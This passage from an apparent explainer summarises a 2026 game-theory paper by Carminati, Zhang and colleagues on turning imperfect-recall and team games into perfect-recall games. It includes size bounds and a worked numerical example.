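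Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, convert two-player zero-sum games into games with perfect recall, which standard methods can solve. They assume that players always know how many moves have been made, which rules out absentmindedness. They mainly study players who can coordinate by a random draw before the game, like the shooter with her coin.

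The size of the converted game depends on the number of acts b, the length of play d and a number k that measures how much a player can forget. In the worst case it grows like b to the power dk. By storing each player's options as a network instead of a tree, Carminati and colleagues reduce this to the size of the original game times (b + 1) to the power k + 1. With two acts, ten moves, k = 3 and an original tree of 2,047 points, the bound falls from about a billion to about 166,000. In their experiments, the method was much faster than its rivals when k was small.
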